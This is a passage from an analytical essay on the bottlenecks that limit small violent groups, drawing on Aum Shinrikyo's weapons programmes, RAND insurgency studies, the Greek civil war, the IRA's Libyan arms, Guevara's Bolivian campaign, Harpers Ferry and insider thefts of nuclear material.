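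If the task was too hard for Aum Shinrikyo, later groups with similar means should also fail, however well organised they are, until the task becomes easier. If Aum failed through its own mistakes, a more disciplined group with the same money might succeed, and Aum's failure is little reassurance about other groups.

The sect's chemical programme produced a working weapon and its biological programme did not, although the same leader, money, secrecy and habit of exaggeration were behind both. Bungling that affected both equally cannot explain the difference. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to get than biological ones, and they offer a rule of thumb: people making conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The comparison is imperfect because different people ran the two programmes and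 Endo was poorly suited to his. A better-suited biologist might have narrowed the gap.

Bleek calls Aum's failure with biological weapons overdetermined, meaning that more than one thing was enough to cause it. Aum could not obtain an effective agent, and he thinks that even with one, the group would probably have been unable to make or spread it effectively. He judges obtaining the agent to be the greatest hurdle and spreading it a lesser but real one.

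The bungling was also arguably typical. Rosenau suggests that cults may be the groups least suited to this work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere impairs scientific judgement. Few groups want mass death for its own sake, and those that do are more likely than most to be run by someone like Asahara. If so, the bungling will recur and is part of what prevents misuse. Secrecy and fear of the leader come with this kind of project, whoever runs it. But Rosenau's point is about cults, and it would not hold for a small, sober group whose members had worked together in a laboratory before they turned to violence.

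The later record cannot settle whether difficulty is what prevents these attacks. In 2001, a highly trained researcher at an American biodefence laboratory posted anthrax to politicians and news organisations. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* reports that after this and Aum's attack, several prominent people predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. The database search described earlier found very few deaths from biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which is consistent with the difficulty explanation. But Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind, and because almost nobody has tried since, such attacks could be easier than they look. The researcher had both the access and the practised skill that Aum lacked, which also fits the view that these were the real obstacles.

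Difficulty explains the biological programme's failure better than bungling does, though bungling made a hard task harder. The chemical programme's shortcomings seem to owe more to bungling than to difficulty. Danzig and colleagues found that this programme was even more capable than the subway attack suggested. More people might have died in Tokyo if the sect had learned to spread the agent effectively, and *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* adds that members had produced it hastily. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, had already concluded that non-state groups could make chemical and biological agents. The evidence from Aum supports him on chemical agents.

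### Persistence and time

Aum persisted through failures that would have discouraged most people. Asahara eventually concluded from the sect's biological failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. The sect continued its chemical work and, within a year of the Matsumoto attack, was using sarin in Tokyo. Danzig and colleagues find this persistence the most worrying part. They argue that a group's failures in pursuing such weapons may be more of a warning than a comfort, because a group that persists may eventually succeed.

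Danzig compared a group's repeated attempts to Russian roulette, in which a player keeps pulling the trigger on empty chambers until one is loaded. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, the chance of a shot is about 17 percent on the first pull and about 60 percent over five pulls. Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, eventual success can become likely if nobody stops the group from trying again.

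The comparison to Russian roulette assumes that each attempt has some chance of success. If a group lacks something it needs, and repeating the attempt does not supply it, the chance of success stays near zero however often it tries. Aum's biological programme was probably close to this, since the sect tried for years and never obtained an effective agent. Persistence works better when a group learns from each attempt, because people acquire tacit knowledge through practice. Given enough time, a group without a teacher can partly teach itself. Aum's chemists seem to have done this, and most of the danger that Danzig describes comes from groups in their position.

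Most groups have little time. Many terrorist groups end within a year, while Aum had about five years between its first attempts and the subway attack, partly because of the police. Danzig and colleagues call the pursuit of the sect remarkably lax. The columnist David Ignatius, whom Wittes quotes, wrote that police had evidence the sect was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

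Even so, the little pressure the police applied had a large effect. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraudulently buying land, not knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The sect's leaders assumed a raid was coming, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities and did not restart the biological work until 1992.

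## Keeping weapons, money and recruits coming

Aum Shinrikyo's plotters wanted a weapon that could kill a great many people at once. Most armed groups plan to fight for years, so they also need a supply of ammunition, money and recruits. How much they need depends on how fast they use it up.

Suppose a band holds 60,000 rounds of ammunition, fires 10,000 a month and receives 8,000. Its store shrinks by 2,000 rounds a month, so it can fight for two and a half years. If the government blocks the deliveries, the store will last six months. The blockade doesn't weaken the band immediately, and the band may win its next few fights, but it will probably lose the war unless it finds another source.

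The band could make its ammunition last by fighting less. If it fires 2,500 rounds a month, it can go on for two years, though it will do less damage and may have to give up territory. Cutting off supplies can therefore make a group less active without defeating it. It also hurts some groups much more than others, because an army defending a mountain range uses far more ammunition than a cell that plants a bomb every few weeks.

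### Thirty insurgencies, then seventy-one

Two RAND studies compared supply with the outcomes of whole wars. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill, covered the 30 insurgencies that they counted as both beginning and ending between 1978 and 2008. Governments won eight and insurgents won 22, counting each mixed outcome as a win for the side that came out better. The researchers divided each war into phases and recorded which of 76 factors were present in each phase. They then used the factors from the final phase to test 20 approaches to fighting an insurgency.

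One approach was to reduce the insurgents' "tangible support", meaning their ability to replace people, equipment, money, intelligence and places of safety. The researchers judged this by ten factors, including whether less help was crossing the border, whether the insurgents could keep up their numbers, and whether the government had disrupted their recruiting or finances. A government counted as having reduced tangible support if it achieved at least three. All eight winning governments did, and none of the 22 losing governments achieved more than two.

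In *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008*, Paul, Clarke and Grill call the ability to cut tangible support the single best predictor of government success, and no other approach separated the wins from the losses perfectly. It was only narrowly the best, since reducing the flow across borders, taken alone, occurred in all eight wins and just one loss. The researchers also chose the threshold of three after looking at the data, because it divided wins from losses best, and they accept that this showed each approach in its best light. Winning governments did so many things right at once that a further analysis found 16 combinations of approaches that explained the outcomes equally well. Their later journal article, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (2012), says more cautiously that tangible support "appears to be a critical center of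 gravity".

The follow-up study, *Paths to Victory* (2013), is a better test because the threshold already existed. RAND extended the list to 71 insurgencies completed between 1944 and 2010. The main analysis left out 12 of them, eleven because the end of colonial rule or apartheid had largely decided them and one because its outcome was unclear. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59. All 28 had substantially reduced the insurgents' tangible support, and only two governments did so and still lost. The 59 include all 30 wars from the earlier study, and the rule had no exceptions there, so both exceptions probably come from the 29 new wars. If so, the rule held in 27 of 29 wars that were not used to produce it. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although much the same team coded both sets.

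Two other factors were present in every government win. One was commitment and motivation, meaning that the government and its forces were trying to defeat the insurgents rather than enrich themselves, prolong the war to keep foreign aid coming, or avoid combat. The other was flexibility and adaptability, meaning that they could adjust when the insurgents changed strategy or tactics. No government that had both and also cut tangible support lost. The insurgents won all 17 wars in which the government lacked commitment, so cutting supply seems to be necessary for a government to win but not enough by itself.

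Weapons, money and recruits often come from local people, but where they came from elsewhere, the outcome usually tracked the supplies rather than popular opinion. Hazelton argues in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* that governments can win without popular support or good-governance reforms, but she too counts reducing the flow of resources to insurgents among the requirements for victory.

These results need care when applied to small groups, because many of the insurgents had thousands of fighters and held territory. Christopher Paul also writes in *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013) that no government won unless its forces were strong enough to make the insurgents fight as guerrillas. A group of a few hundred people has to fight that way from the start.

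Cutting supply also takes a long time to work. RAND found that wars ended sooner once governments had reduced tangible support. But even after a winning government had more good practices in place than bad ones, the war typically lasted another 69 months.

### Why money does not easily become ammunition

Even a rich group may struggle to buy its way around a blocked route, Hazen (2013) argues in *What rebels want*. She studied rebel groups in the civil wars in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire, doing research in all three countries and conducting dozens of interviews. She found that the groups' access to resources rose and fell, and that they often went without things when they needed them. This contradicts a common view that rebels can get what they want when they need it by selling diamonds or cocoa.

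A commander with a warehouse of cocoa has to find a buyer willing to deal with rebels and get the cocoa to him. Then he has to find an arms dealer who has the right ammunition and trusts him to pay, and someone has to let the crates across a border. Each step takes time and gives somebody the chance to refuse or inform. Diamonds are easier to carry than cocoa, but the ammunition is just as heavy. Like the French extremist who took €16,000 to Ukraine, the commander can have enough money and still lack a reliable seller.

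Hazen also counts safe haven and diplomatic support as resources. A rebel group has to get these from a neighbouring government, because it cannot buy them from a dealer, and that government may have its own reasons to stop providing them.

Shortages affected whether the rebels preferred to fight or negotiate. Groups with fewer resources had fewer options, and Hazen found that talks became more likely to succeed as those options narrowed. A lasting settlement was most likely when the rebels saw negotiation as the only way to get what they wanted. Hazen adds that for groups that built lasting support networks, war was always more attractive than peace. A group may therefore agree to talks during a shortage and go back to fighting when deliveries resume, so a government that blocks a route for six months may stop the fighting only for that long.

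If Hazen is right, some of the groups that Jones and Libicki recorded as ending through politics may have run short of supplies first, as the FMLN did in El Salvador. But her evidence comes from three wars in one part of West Africa. A group short of ammunition is often also losing ground, so it is hard to tell whether the rebels negotiated because of shortages or defeats.

### Greece and the Yugoslav border

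The Democratic Army of Greece, the communist side in the Greek civil war, had about 16,000 fighters by late 1946, so it was not a small group. It depended heavily on neighbouring Yugoslavia, Bulgaria and Albania, which all helped to supply it. Its fighters would attack an outpost and then slip over the border, where the Greek army could not follow. According to Origins' *Greek Civil War, 1946-1949* (2016), Yugoslavia was its main centre for training and supply.

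After the Soviet Union broke with Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, in 1948, the Greek communists sided with the Soviet Union. Tito closed the border in July 1949, which trapped several thousand fighters in Yugoslavia and in Thrace, in north-eastern Greece. The Albanian border stayed open but was a poor replacement. Later that year the communists' Democratic Army lost its last battles, in the Grammos and Vitsi mountains.

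The rebel army was already in serious trouble when Tito closed the border, so the closure may not have been decisive. In 1948 the army's leaders had switched from guerrilla raids to conventional battles, which exposed it to the Greek air force and to encirclement. It probably also lost people and used up ammunition faster, just as both were becoming harder to replace. Meanwhile, American money and advisers were strengthening the government's forces. In January 1949 a new government commander, Alexander Papagos, began clearing and holding one area at a time, and he moved more than 800,000 villagers away from the fighting. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, government troops cleared southern Greece that spring, before Tito closed the border.

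If the border had stayed open, the Democratic Army could probably have retreated into Yugoslavia again and survived the autumn. But it would still have faced a larger, American-backed army and probably would not have won the war, so the closure mainly affected when it was defeated.

Other shortages may have hurt the guerrillas more than the loss of Yugoslav deliveries. *Greek Tragedy*, in the Claremont Review of Books, attributes their loss of supplies to the resettlement of villages as well as to the border. RAND instead describes the insurgents as relying almost entirely on foreign help, in which case emptying the villages would have done them little harm. However, RAND also records that peasants supported the fighters, often under duress, and that Papagos's resettlement hindered their logistics. In *The Withered Vine*, Shrader attributes the defeat to shortages of manpower and supplies,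 and to splits in the Communist Party over foreign policy and how to use its army. On this account, Yugoslav deliveries could have made up for only some of what the army lacked.

### The Eksund

The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict, was much smaller than the Democratic Army and also had a foreign state as a supplier. The Independent's *The links between Libya and the IRA* reports that four Libyan shipments in the mid-1980s brought it about a thousand Kalashnikov rifles, along with Semtex explosive, heavy machine guns and anti-aircraft missiles. French customs officers captured a fifth shipment, which was to be the largest, aboard the Eksund in the Bay of Biscay. *The Libyan Connection* (Younge, 2024) dates the capture to 30 October 1987, while The Independent dates it to November.

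The capture was a success for the British and Irish authorities, but it came late. A confidential paper in the National Archives of Ireland (1990) warned that it was "no cause for complacency", because the earlier deliveries had probably landed about 100 tonnes of equipment. By then the authorities had recovered just over 300 of the rifles. If The Independent's total is right, more than 600 were still missing. The IRA had also used or lost more than a tonne of Semtex in about three years, and it kept up its campaign for much of the following decade. The Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Future Government must secure compensation for Gaddafi sponsored terrorism victims* (2017) concluded that Libyan weapons, money and training had prolonged and worsened the conflict.

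The IRA had a very large store of arms and used it slowly. It fought mostly through bombings and shootings by small teams, so 100 tonnes could last for years, and it could keep fighting without the fifth delivery, carried by the Eksund. That cargo included about a million rounds of ammunition, which would have been most useful for fighting on a larger scale. Its capture may therefore have prevented an escalation, although it did not stop the campaign. Stopping the first shipment would probably have mattered more, because the IRA would then have had no Libyan arms to fall back on.

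A clandestine group that uses few weapons may need only one or two successful deliveries of them. It still needs a steady supply of money and recruits, because it has to house its members and replace those who are arrested.

### Finding another source

A group that loses a supplier can look for a replacement. RAND lists self-supply, looting, purchase and outside sources, which include local people, foreign states, emigrants and other armed groups. A restaurant owner needs only one site, but a group can draw on several sources of supply at once, and they add up:

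supply = gifts + purchases + capture and theft + own production

To defeat a group, a government has to keep the group's total supply from all sources below what it uses until its reserves run out. The government can leave some small sources open, but closing the largest may achieve little if the others can grow to replace it. Governments that restrict advanced AI chips face a similar problem because buyers can turn to smugglers.

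Capturing weapons works best for a group that is already doing well, because a group that has begun to lose overruns fewer outposts and so takes fewer rifles just when it needs them most. Stealing from state stocks depends on badly guarded depots or a guard who will cooperate. Groups can also make weapons, and RAND notes that insurgents have built increasingly deadly bombs from rudimentary materials. But a workshop that can make a bomb can't easily make an anti-aircraft missile, so homemade weapons replace some deliveries much better than others.

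Armed groups find it harder to replace people than bombs, and solving one shortage can worsen another. The Democratic Army kept up its numbers by forcing villagers to join, including many teenage girls, and it seized food from peasants. These methods kept the army going for a time but turned rural people against it, so it became more dependent on foreign help.

RAND's finding means that governments win when they create a real shortage, but closing a particular supply route may not create one, because insurgents may find substitutes. RAND judged tangible support partly by results, such as whether the insurgents could still replenish their resources and keep up their numbers. A government that closed a border would therefore have met few of the ten factors if the insurgents replaced everything they had lost. In the 2010 data, Burundi's rebels won even though less help was reaching them across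 the border.

### Whether defeat causes the shortage

Losing groups also tend to lose their suppliers. A foreign patron may see no point in arming the losing side, recruits stay home, and dealers worry that the group won't survive to pay them. The government may also capture the territory that supplies passed through. If groups usually lost their supplies because they were already losing, RAND would have found much the same pattern even without supply ever deciding a war.

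RAND's method makes it hard to rule out that the losing side ran short because it was losing. The main comparison uses conditions in the final phase, when that side may already have been close to collapse. Several of the ten factors also happen to almost any army that is being beaten. Its numbers fall, its recruiting suffers and it struggles to replace its losses, and those three factors alone meet RAND's threshold. The researchers acknowledge the objection that "you win because you are winning", but reply that they make no strong causal claims and that there are good theoretical reasons to think cutting supply helps. RAND also did not have a second analyst code each war independently, which the researchers say would have cost too much, so an analyst who knew the outcome may have been more likely to see a shortage on the losing side.

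A stronger test is to look for suppliers who changed course for reasons unrelated to how the war was going. Tito's quarrel with Stalin is a fairly good example because it was not about Greece. But the Greek communists were already losing when Tito closed the border, so the closure could only hasten a defeat that was probably coming anyway.

The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting French rule in Indochina, defeated the French after a supply route opened. It controlled more than half the countryside by 1947 but lost most evenly matched battles in the late 1940s. The communists then won the civil war in China, and from 1950 China and the Soviet Union sent the Viet Minh arms, including heavy weapons and artillery. In 1954 the Viet Minh defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu, even though the United States was by then paying more than 80 percent of France's war budget. Events in Indochina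 did not determine when the Chinese civil war ended, so the new supplies are more likely to have been a cause of the Viet Minh's success than a result of it. The French government's weak commitment also contributed, and RAND classes the war among those that the end of colonialism helped to decide.

Indochina is good evidence that supply can change the course of a war between armies. The evidence is much weaker for a group of a few hundred, which uses far less and can keep fighting for years with supplies it has already hidden. The Libyan shipments greatly increased the IRA's capacity for violence but did not bring it victory, and it kept fighting after it lost the Eksund shipment.

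## Local support

Local support includes active help, silence and tolerance. Active help means feeding, guiding or hiding fighters, or joining them. Silence means that people don't tell the police what they know, even when asked or offered a reward. Rifles buried under a barn floor, for example, stay hidden only if the farmer and anyone he tells keep quiet. Tolerance is weaker, because people put up with the group and do nothing to drive it out but may answer truthfully if the police question them.

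Silence is more fragile than active help. Ten farmers who sell food to a band can make up for ten who refuse, but a single informer can reveal the camp of even a popular band. Suppose 200 adults in a village know where a band is camped, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the police in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tells that month is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Neighbours influence one another, so real villages probably vary more, with some staying silent for years and others giving the band up in a day. Some of the 40 percent of endings that Jones and Libicki attribute to policing may have begun with an informer.

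Insider help needs only one person in the right post, such as a guard with a key. A group seeking local support needs many villagers, who have no such access, and it can't easily bribe them all. Coup plotters need a combination of the two, since they have to win over many soldiers and officials, each of whom holds a post.

### Guevara's theory

Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who helped Fidel Castro take power in Cuba in 1959, thought a small band could create the support it lacked. In *Guerrilla Warfare*, he drew three lessons from Cuba: popular forces can defeat an army; revolutionaries need not wait until all the conditions for revolution exist, because the insurrection can create them; and in the underdeveloped parts of the Americas, the countryside is the place to fight.

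*Che In Bolivia* (Lamberg, 1970) describes how a small guerrilla force was supposed to win local support. An armed band, which Guevara's followers called a *foco*, would start fighting in a rural area. Peasants who wanted land of their own would join it, and it would grow until it could beat a national army. Guevara, Castro and the French writer Régis Debray also came to believe that the political side of the movement, including the Communist Party, should take orders from the guerrillas.

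But Guevara (1963) also wrote that guerrilla warfare is "not possible" without the support of the peasants and workers of the region. The two claims are compatible if a band can survive on a little support while it gains more. Whether the theory works then depends on how much support the band needs at the start.

Lamberg thinks the Cubans misread their own revolution. In his account, a revolutionary situation existed in Cuba before Castro's band formed, and the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, was weak. Castro won over Cuban democrats by being deliberately vague about his ideology, and parties elsewhere in Latin America and liberals in the United States helped him. If Lamberg is right, Castro's band did not have to create much of the support that carried it to power.

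### Bolivia, 1966 and 1967

Guevara tested the theory in south-eastern Bolivia, which he wanted to make the centre of a war reaching into Peru and Argentina. He arrived at a ranch on the Ñancahuazú river in November 1966, posing as a Uruguayan businessman. His force grew to about 50, including 17 Cubans, 29 Bolivians and three Peruvians. It had weapons and, at first, money and regular contact with Havana.

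On 31 December Mario Monje, the head of Bolivia's pro-Soviet Communist Party, visited Guevara's camp. According to Guevara's field diary, *El Diario del Che Guevara en Bolivia* (2021 edition), Monje wanted to direct the war, politically and militarily, for as long as it stayed in Bolivia. Guevara refused, and the party's leaders gave him no active help. Guevara thought the break might slow recruitment but would free him from political commitments. Most of his Bolivian fighters were unemployed miners, former taxi drivers or students, and Lamberg reports that a third of them eventually deserted or cooperated with the authorities after capture.

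The local farmers had little reason to join Guevara's guerrillas. They were poor, but they owned their land, and the oil industry at nearby Camiri employed those who could not live from farming. President René Barrientos had courted peasant organisations and was popular with them. The farmers regarded even miners from north-western Bolivia as foreigners, and Cubans even more so. In January Guevara's men began learning Quechua, a language of the Andean highlands, but the farmhands they met in April were Guaraní. In February Guevara judged that a farmer named Rojas could neither help the guerrillas nor foresee the danger he might bring them.

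In March, before Guevara was ready to fight, three Bolivian deserters told the army about the camp. The guerrillas ambushed the first patrol and killed seven soldiers, but they then had to abandon the camp and keep moving. The fighting trapped four visitors who were supposed to carry Guevara's plans abroad or run his contacts in the city. The army captured two of them, Debray and the Argentine artist Ciro Bustos, in April. The other two stayed with the guerrillas and later died. One was Tamara Bunke, known as Tania, who was Guevara's main link with the capital. Soldiers had found compromising papers in her jeep. In mid-April Guevara split his force, expecting the separation to last a few days, but the two halves never met again.

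In his monthly summary for April, he wrote that isolation was total and that no one had joined. He hoped that "planned terror", as The Spectator's *Slender means* translates it, would make most peasants neutral and that their support would come later. In June he wrote that he had to operate permanently in populated areas to win recruits, but needed more than his 24 men to do so. He added that the army was turning whole communities into informers through fear or deception. In September he wrote that the peasants gave no help at all and were becoming informers.

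The second half of the force, under a Cuban known as Joaquín, walked into an ambush at a river crossing on 31 August. Guevara March, Guevara's son, attributes the ambush to a betrayal, and historians generally identify the betrayer as Honorato Rojas, the farmer the guerrillas had met in February. By early September Guevara had heard that soldiers had beaten Rojas and eaten everything he had.

On 22 September the guerrillas held a meeting in Alto Seco, a village of about 50 houses, where fifteen peasants listened in silence. One young man offered to act as a guide, but the local official had apparently already left to warn the army. Four days later the guerrillas reached La Higuera and found that nearly all the men had gone. Soldiers ambushed the guerrillas outside the village and killed three of them. On 8 October the army captured Guevara, and according to widely published reports soldiers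 shot him the next day.

### Which failure caused the others

The peasants had little to do with the guerrillas' loss of contact with the outside world. Deserters and captured papers exposed the group, and the early fighting trapped its messengers. Monje's refusal also contributed, because the party could have supplied steadier recruits and a stronger city network than Guevara's, which had at most 15 people.

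Bolivian peasants did not join Guevara's guerrillas mainly because they owned land, liked the president and disliked foreigners. Better radios would not have changed this. In August Guevara wrote that the lack of recruits was logical because his men had had so little contact with the peasants. He was partly right, since the band hid until March and spent most of its time on the move afterwards. But the guerrillas had a chance to make their case in Alto Seco and still recruited nobody.

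The lack of local recruits was one reason people informed on the guerrillas. A band of 24 could not stay in a village to protect it, so a farmer who helped them would face the army alone when it returned, perhaps the next morning. Local recruits might also have restored the broken contacts. In June a young farmer called Paulino warned the guerrillas that one of three visiting pig traders was a police officer, and he agreed to carry their messages to the city of Cochabamba. A few dozen helpers like him would have given Guevara warnings and couriers. Of the three failures, the lack of local recruits did the most to cause or worsen the others.

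Lamberg ranks the causes differently. He puts the theory first, because it led Guevara to ignore Bolivian conditions and refuse to share control. He ranks tactical mistakes second, including a fragile city network, almost no security and a badly chosen region, and military blunders last. Yet he also thinks the tactical mistakes alone would have doomed the campaign. If so, local support was one of several bottlenecks, and a friendlier population might only have prolonged the war. However, the choice of region was both a tactical mistake and a main reason for the lack of local support, so a better region would have solved part of each problem.

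Other campaigns in Latin America also suggest that guerrillas need local support. Lamberg found that no band on the Cuban model had seriously threatened a government, and that those in Peru and Argentina had collapsed quickly. A few guerrilla forces with more peasant support, including one led by Colombia's Communist Party, did somewhat better. In 1970 he thought the Colombian force had disintegrated, but it survived as the FARC and fought until a peace agreement in 2016. Its peasant support probably helped it last, but so did remote territory and, later, cocaine money.

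### Harpers Ferry

John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry, Virginia, shows that a small group can capture a large supply of weapons and still fail without local support. On 16 October 1859 Brown, a white abolitionist, led 21 men into the town and seized a federal armoury that held about 100,000 rifles and muskets. He meant to arm enslaved people and start a rebellion across the South. No uprising followed. The raiders brought in some enslaved people from nearby farms, but only a handful fought. Townspeople and militia surrounded the raiders the next day, and US Marines under Robert E. Lee ended the raid about 36 hours after it began. Virginia hanged Brown and six of his men.

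Guevara had to persuade farmers who were fairly content, while Brown was appealing to people with strong reasons to want him to win. Most of them had no warning, because telling them in advance would have risked betrayal. Most who heard of the raid learned of it from strangers, after it had begun and armed men were closing in. Secrecy also hurt Aum Shinrikyo, which could not ask outside experts for advice without revealing its plans.

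People may also want a revolt to succeed without being willing to join it. Guevara warned in instructions for his city network, printed in *The Bolivian Diary* (2005), that sympathisers' support would depend on the risk to them. An enslaved person in Virginia who joined a failed revolt would probably die for it, and joining was safer only if many others did too.

Suppose that 500 people near the armoury want to rise, but each will do so only once at least 100 others are fighting. If 22 raiders arrive, nobody joins them, but if 100 arrive, all 500 do. The outcome depends on the size of the initial group, even though local people want the same thing in both cases. Guevara's theory could therefore be right in some places and badly wrong in others. An insurrection can create its own support if it starts above the threshold, and a weak government lowers the threshold by making it less dangerous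 to join. A band that starts below the threshold is stuck in the vicious circle that Guevara described in June 1967.

More rifles would not have helped Brown, so access was no longer his bottleneck. With several hundred local fighters, he could probably have left the town and held out longer in the hills. He would still have faced southern militias and the federal army, so local support was probably one bottleneck among several. He also stayed in the armoury until the militia had cut off his escape. The abolitionist leader Frederick Douglass had refused to join because he expected the town to be a trap.

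### Local ties as a restraint

Kempkey and colleagues argue that depending on local people also restrains a group. If the group kills indiscriminately where it lives, some of the dead will be relatives of people who feed it.

Guevara's conduct in Bolivia fits the argument fairly well, since his guerrillas became harsher as their hopes of winning over the peasants faded. His first communiqué promised that no peasant would have reason to complain of his men, except those who served the army as guides or informers. The guerrillas often paid for pigs and maize, and in May they left an absent householder a note listing the damage they had done. By September they were using threats to get food. In Alto Seco they emptied the shop of the official who had gone to warn the army, and Guevara refused when the official's wife pleaded for payment. But hunger is another possible explanation, and the plan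 for terror dates from April, when Guevara still expected the peasants to come round.

The need for local support mainly protects the people on whom a group depends. A movement may be careful at home and kill strangers in another country, especially if its supporters approve. Fear can replace loyalty, since people will keep quiet about a group that punishes informers. But the group has to be present to carry out its threats, which gives large forces an advantage over a small band that moves every night.

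A group that doesn't need local supporters goes without their help but also escapes their restraint. Aum Shinrikyo got its money and labour from its own members and did not depend on the goodwill of outsiders. The researcher who posted anthrax in 2001 needed neither recruits nor neighbours. In Kempkey and colleagues' model of expected harm, losing local help lowers the chance of success, while losing restraint raises the possible severity. Guevara's campaign needed so much local help that it could not survive without it. A lone attacker may need almost none, so the lack of restraint matters more.

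### Which aims need a population

People can inform on a group only if they know something about it. A few plotters in a city flat don't need their neighbours' silence if the neighbours notice nothing. Kempkey and colleagues add that working alone removes the risk of talking to an informer. A group therefore depends more on other people's silence the larger it is and the longer it stays in one place.

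A group planning a single attack can usually rely on secrecy instead of local support. Aum Shinrikyo was able to attack even without complete secrecy, because the police did little about its neighbours' complaint of a foul smell. With better policing, the group would have needed its neighbours to stay silent.

A group that carries out bombings for years needs local support. Its members have to live somewhere, store explosives and replace people whom the police arrest, so they need at least some active helpers and many other residents who won't report them. A foreign patron can supply the weapons but can't stop residents from going to the police.

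To hold territory, a group needs a population that pays taxes, grows food and reports approaching soldiers. RAND found that supplies from elsewhere usually counted for more than popular opinion, but many of the insurgents it studied were numerous enough to force people to cooperate. A group of a few hundred can do that in a few villages at most, so it needs much more voluntary support to govern a region. In July 1967 Guevara's band captured the town of Samaipata but did not have enough people to hold it.

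## Insider help at guarded facilities

*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide revised in 2020 by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to a nuclear site, its material or its sensitive information who could commit a crime there or help someone else do so. This includes contractors, inspectors and suppliers as well as employees. An engineer at an AI company who can access a model's weights is an insider in the same sense.

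The agency's 2008 guide defined an insider as a kind of adversary, which made bad intent part of the definition. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, objected that people who mean no harm can also cause serious incidents. The newer definition includes many people who would never help a small group, which needs one of the few who would.

Some insiders help willingly, for money, belief or revenge, and some approach the group themselves. Rodney Wilkinson, who had access to the unfinished Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa, offered his help to the African National Congress and set off bombs at the plant for it in 1982.

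Some insiders act under threat. In 2004 thieves with alleged links to the Provisional IRA took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland after kidnapping the families of two managers. Prosecutors later charged one manager with being a willing participant, but the court acquitted him. Even after a full investigation, it can be hard to tell whether an insider was forced to help.

An insider may help without knowing it. The IAEA's example is an employee who clicks a link in a disguised email and so lets an attacker into the network. An insider may also act alone. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, when the rouble was collapsing and his salary no longer covered his costs.

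### Who steals nuclear material

Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases the material disappeared without anyone noticing, and they infer that insiders took it too. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, reports that insiders carried out all but one of the documented thefts, and that an outsider carried out the remaining one with inside help.

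Bunn (2017), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, counts only about 20 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium in 25 years, mostly from Russia, and several may come from the same theft. Investigators know how only some of these thefts happened. Suppose they know how ten happened. Even if outsiders committed one theft in five without insider help, there would be about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten known thefts involved insiders. The record is therefore good evidence that insiders commit most nuclear thefts, but weaker evidence that outsiders cannot succeed without them.

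Thefts that nobody discovered are also missing from the record. In nearly all known cases, police seized the material before the site noticed the loss, so other thefts have probably gone undiscovered. These are unlikely to be break-ins, which tend to leave damage and witnesses, so including them would probably strengthen the finding about insiders.

None of the seizures has a clear link to terrorists, and most of the thieves seem to have been opportunists who stole first and then looked for a buyer. Looking for a buyer increases the risk of being caught, so a thief who already had one would be less likely to appear in the record. The absence of terrorist buyers from the record is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

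Other kinds of attack need insiders less often. Crenshaw (2017), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, describes a database by Gary Ackerman and James Halverson of 80 actual and attempted intrusions at nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2015. Insiders took part in a quarter of them, and in close to half of the more threatening ones. A group that wants to get inside the fence, or to make a political point there, has several ways to do it. Stealing nuclear material is harder, and insider help comes closest to being a bottleneck for that kind of attack.

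### The cost of asking

A group that needs an insider has to find someone in the right post, judge whether he can be trusted, and then tell him enough about the plan for him to agree or refuse. He may report the group to the authorities, as a Ukrainian serviceman did when a French extremist tried to buy rifles from him.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten employees would agree to help, two in ten would report the approach, and the rest would refuse and say nothing. A group that keeps asking until it has enough helpers or somebody reports it would succeed one time in three if it needs one helper, and one time in nine if it needs two. A group that starts with people it already knows will do better, and Aum Shinrikyo may have tried this with a contact at Endo's old university. But few groups know someone at the right facility.

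Thomas Hegghammer, a terrorism researcher, looked with Andreas Dæhli for cases in which terrorists had used or tried to recruit nuclear insiders. In a 2014 panel discussion by Sagan, Hegghammer and colleagues, he reported only one confirmed serious attack among more than 100,000 terrorist incidents, the Koeberg bombing, and at worst a handful of others. Jihadist and far-right writings also contained no detailed discussion of using insiders, although they cover many other tactics at length. He suggested that groups don't try to recruit insiders because they expect to be under surveillance and think they are very unlikely to succeed.

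He acknowledged that this is a hypothesis, and there are others. Most groups don't want nuclear material, so the lack of an insider doesn't explain why they never got any. Crenshaw lists further reasons from the published study: there are few nuclear facilities, most are in countries with little terrorism, and some groups have scruples about such weapons.

Better evidence comes from groups that wanted a nuclear weapon. Al-Qaeda tried to buy nuclear material and recruit insiders in the 1990s, and the National Academies describe these attempts as unsuccessful. Two Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks of September 2001, but Bunn found no convincing evidence that any terrorist group had obtained the material or expertise for a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo also took steps towards a nuclear weapon, including recruitment, but gave up because sarin was easier. Both groups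 had money and a strong motive, so difficulty getting inside help probably held them back, along with other shortages.

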